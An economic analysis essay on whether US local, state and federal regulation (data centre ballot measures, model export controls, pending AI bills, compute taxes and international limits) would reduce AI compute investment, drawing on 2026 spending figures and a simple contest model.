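American towns can refuse to let a company build data centres, though they can't limit how many chips it buys. On 3 November 2026 voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and only one town voted in favour of building (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026, citing CNBC and Bloomberg). Lichtenberg, citing the firm Redbud Consulting, gives a slightly higher count of 44 places that passed restrictions. Voters were angry about electricity bills and pollution (Mahoney, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, 2026).

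The number of votes on data centers is a poor guide to how much investment they will prevent. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts bans and megawatt limits together with zoning decisions about single sites and nonbinding ballot questions. Some towns may have banned projects that no company had proposed, and others may have led developers to build in a neighboring county instead.

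Figures on blocked projects have similar problems. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, found that opponents blocked $18 billion of US projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $250 billion in 2024, according to Fitzgerald, whose figures include Amazon's finance leases, unlike Wachter and Wachter's. But companies spread the cost of a project over several years, and some of them submit plans for more sites than they intend to use. A delay also postpones spending without necessarily reducing it.

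State governments could do much more. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that Texas governor-elect Gina Hinojosa called during the campaign for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions, and that senator-elect James Talarico wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centres. The governor-elect of Georgia has also talked about a pause. A pause in a large state would reduce compute in use almost immediately if sites with power are scarcer than chips. If chips are scarcer, firms would install the same chips elsewhere.

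### Anthropic's withdrawn models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models themselves. It told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including those working legally in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone (*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026)). The models became available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare.

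If this had convinced the hyperscalers that the government would often block the best models, they should have lowered their spending plans. The combined 2026 guidance of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft rose from at least $640 billion in January to $720–745 billion in July, and it was almost the same in October. The comparison is rough because AI revenue and component prices also rose sharply in the spring. Microsoft lowered its forecast between April and July because of an accounting change.

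We could not detect a small effect in these numbers. If managers thought there was a 5 percent chance of the government removing the whole prize, in the contest they would cut spending by 5 percent, or about $37 billion, which we would probably notice. A 1 percent chance would cut it by $7 billion, less than Microsoft's accounting change alone.

The order also applied to only one company. If all five firms in the contest expected one firm's prize to be 10 percent smaller, that firm would cut its spending by 36 percent, from $160 billion to $102 billion. Its four rivals would each raise theirs to $170 billion, so the total would fall by only 2 percent. Anthropic itself spent more on compute in the third quarter than in the whole first half of the year, although much of that spending was under contracts it could not cancel. The episode is therefore decent evidence that a three-week withdrawal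 doesn't disturb investment, but weak evidence about how a permanent licensing system would affect it.

### Expected laws

Share prices should react to news about regulation long before a law takes effect. The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and technology shares had their worst day of the autumn sell-off two days later, though investors had several worries at once.

Construction limits may not have been their main concern. CoreWeave rents out computing power, so scarcer data centres should help it, but the cost of insuring its debt reached a record that day. This is only weak evidence, because CoreWeave also needs new sites to grow. A better test would compare companies that already had permits and power with companies still applying for them.

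The main AI bills in Congress would affect expected profits more than they would affect the price of compute. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals that would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. If approval took three months for every developer, the present value of profits from the model would fall by about 3 percent at a 15 percent required return. The loss could be larger if foreign developers won customers in the meantime.

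The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to others. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which could remove the largest payoffs. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, long enough for a chip bought today to repay much of its cost. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go furthest by pausing advanced AI development. None of these proposals is law, and each would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

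Other bills would affect how much compute is available abroad. ABC News reports that the House has passed one that would extend export controls to remote access, and that senators have proposed bills to track chips and press allies to match US limits on chipmaking equipment.

### Would regulation drive investment away?

AI companies often warn that regulation will push investment elsewhere. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a California safety bill, SB 1047, arguing in part that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state. The governor vetoed the bill. A milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans took effect in January 2026, and AI spending kept growing. But that law caps fines at $1 million per violation, so the continued growth is weak evidence of how spending would respond to stricter rules.

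Supporters of regulation reply that large firms can easily afford to comply. The arithmetic supports them when those costs are fixed. If compliance cost each of the four largest spenders $1 billion a year, the total would be about half a percent of their combined capex. A fixed cost also gives a firm no reason to buy less compute, because the cost is the same however much the firm buys. In the contest, each firm expects a profit of $40 billion and would stay in at any fixed cost below that.

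Small firms may not be able to absorb the same cost. The best evidence comes from GDPR, the EU's data protection law of 2018. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found in 2021 that venture investment in EU technology companies fell relative to investment in American ones after the law took effect. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites initially used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers, and that the market became 17 percent more concentrated as Google gained share. These findings give some support to the industry's warning in the case of start-ups and to the reply in the case of companies like the hyperscalers. Neither study covers a rule that could stop a company from selling its main product, where fixed compliance costs are irrelevant.

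### Rules in one country and in several

When one country acts alone, part of the investment moves elsewhere. Suppose two of the five firms in the contest are in a country that introduces a 10 percent compute tax.

| Who pays the 10% tax | Taxed firms' compute | Untaxed firms' compute | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the five firms | −26% | +11% | −4% |
| All five firms | −9% | – | −9% |

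A tax that every country adopted would reduce those two firms' compute much less, but the world's more than twice as much.

Firms can also keep competing but move their data centres. A tax or moratorium in one place encourages them to build in Canada or the Gulf instead, while a rule that applies to the owner would still cover them there. The five large US hyperscalers own over 70 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). A US rule that applied to their equipment everywhere would therefore cover most of that compute without a treaty. The November export rule instead exempts qualifying American companies in the five named countries (EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026)), so they can keep building in Malaysia and use capacity that Chinese firms might otherwise have rented.

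Firms might welcome a limit that applied to all of them, because halving every firm's compute in the contest would triple each firm's expected profit to $120 billion. But a firm that secretly bought more would gain at the others' expense, so an agreement between countries would need a way to count chips. That is hard at present, and ChinaTalk's estimate for China ranges from 1.8 to 4.8 million H100 equivalents.

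An agreement that left China out could still work for several years. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or compute they rented abroad. To replace the investment that other countries gave up, they would need many more chips, most of them from suppliers in the countries that had signed.
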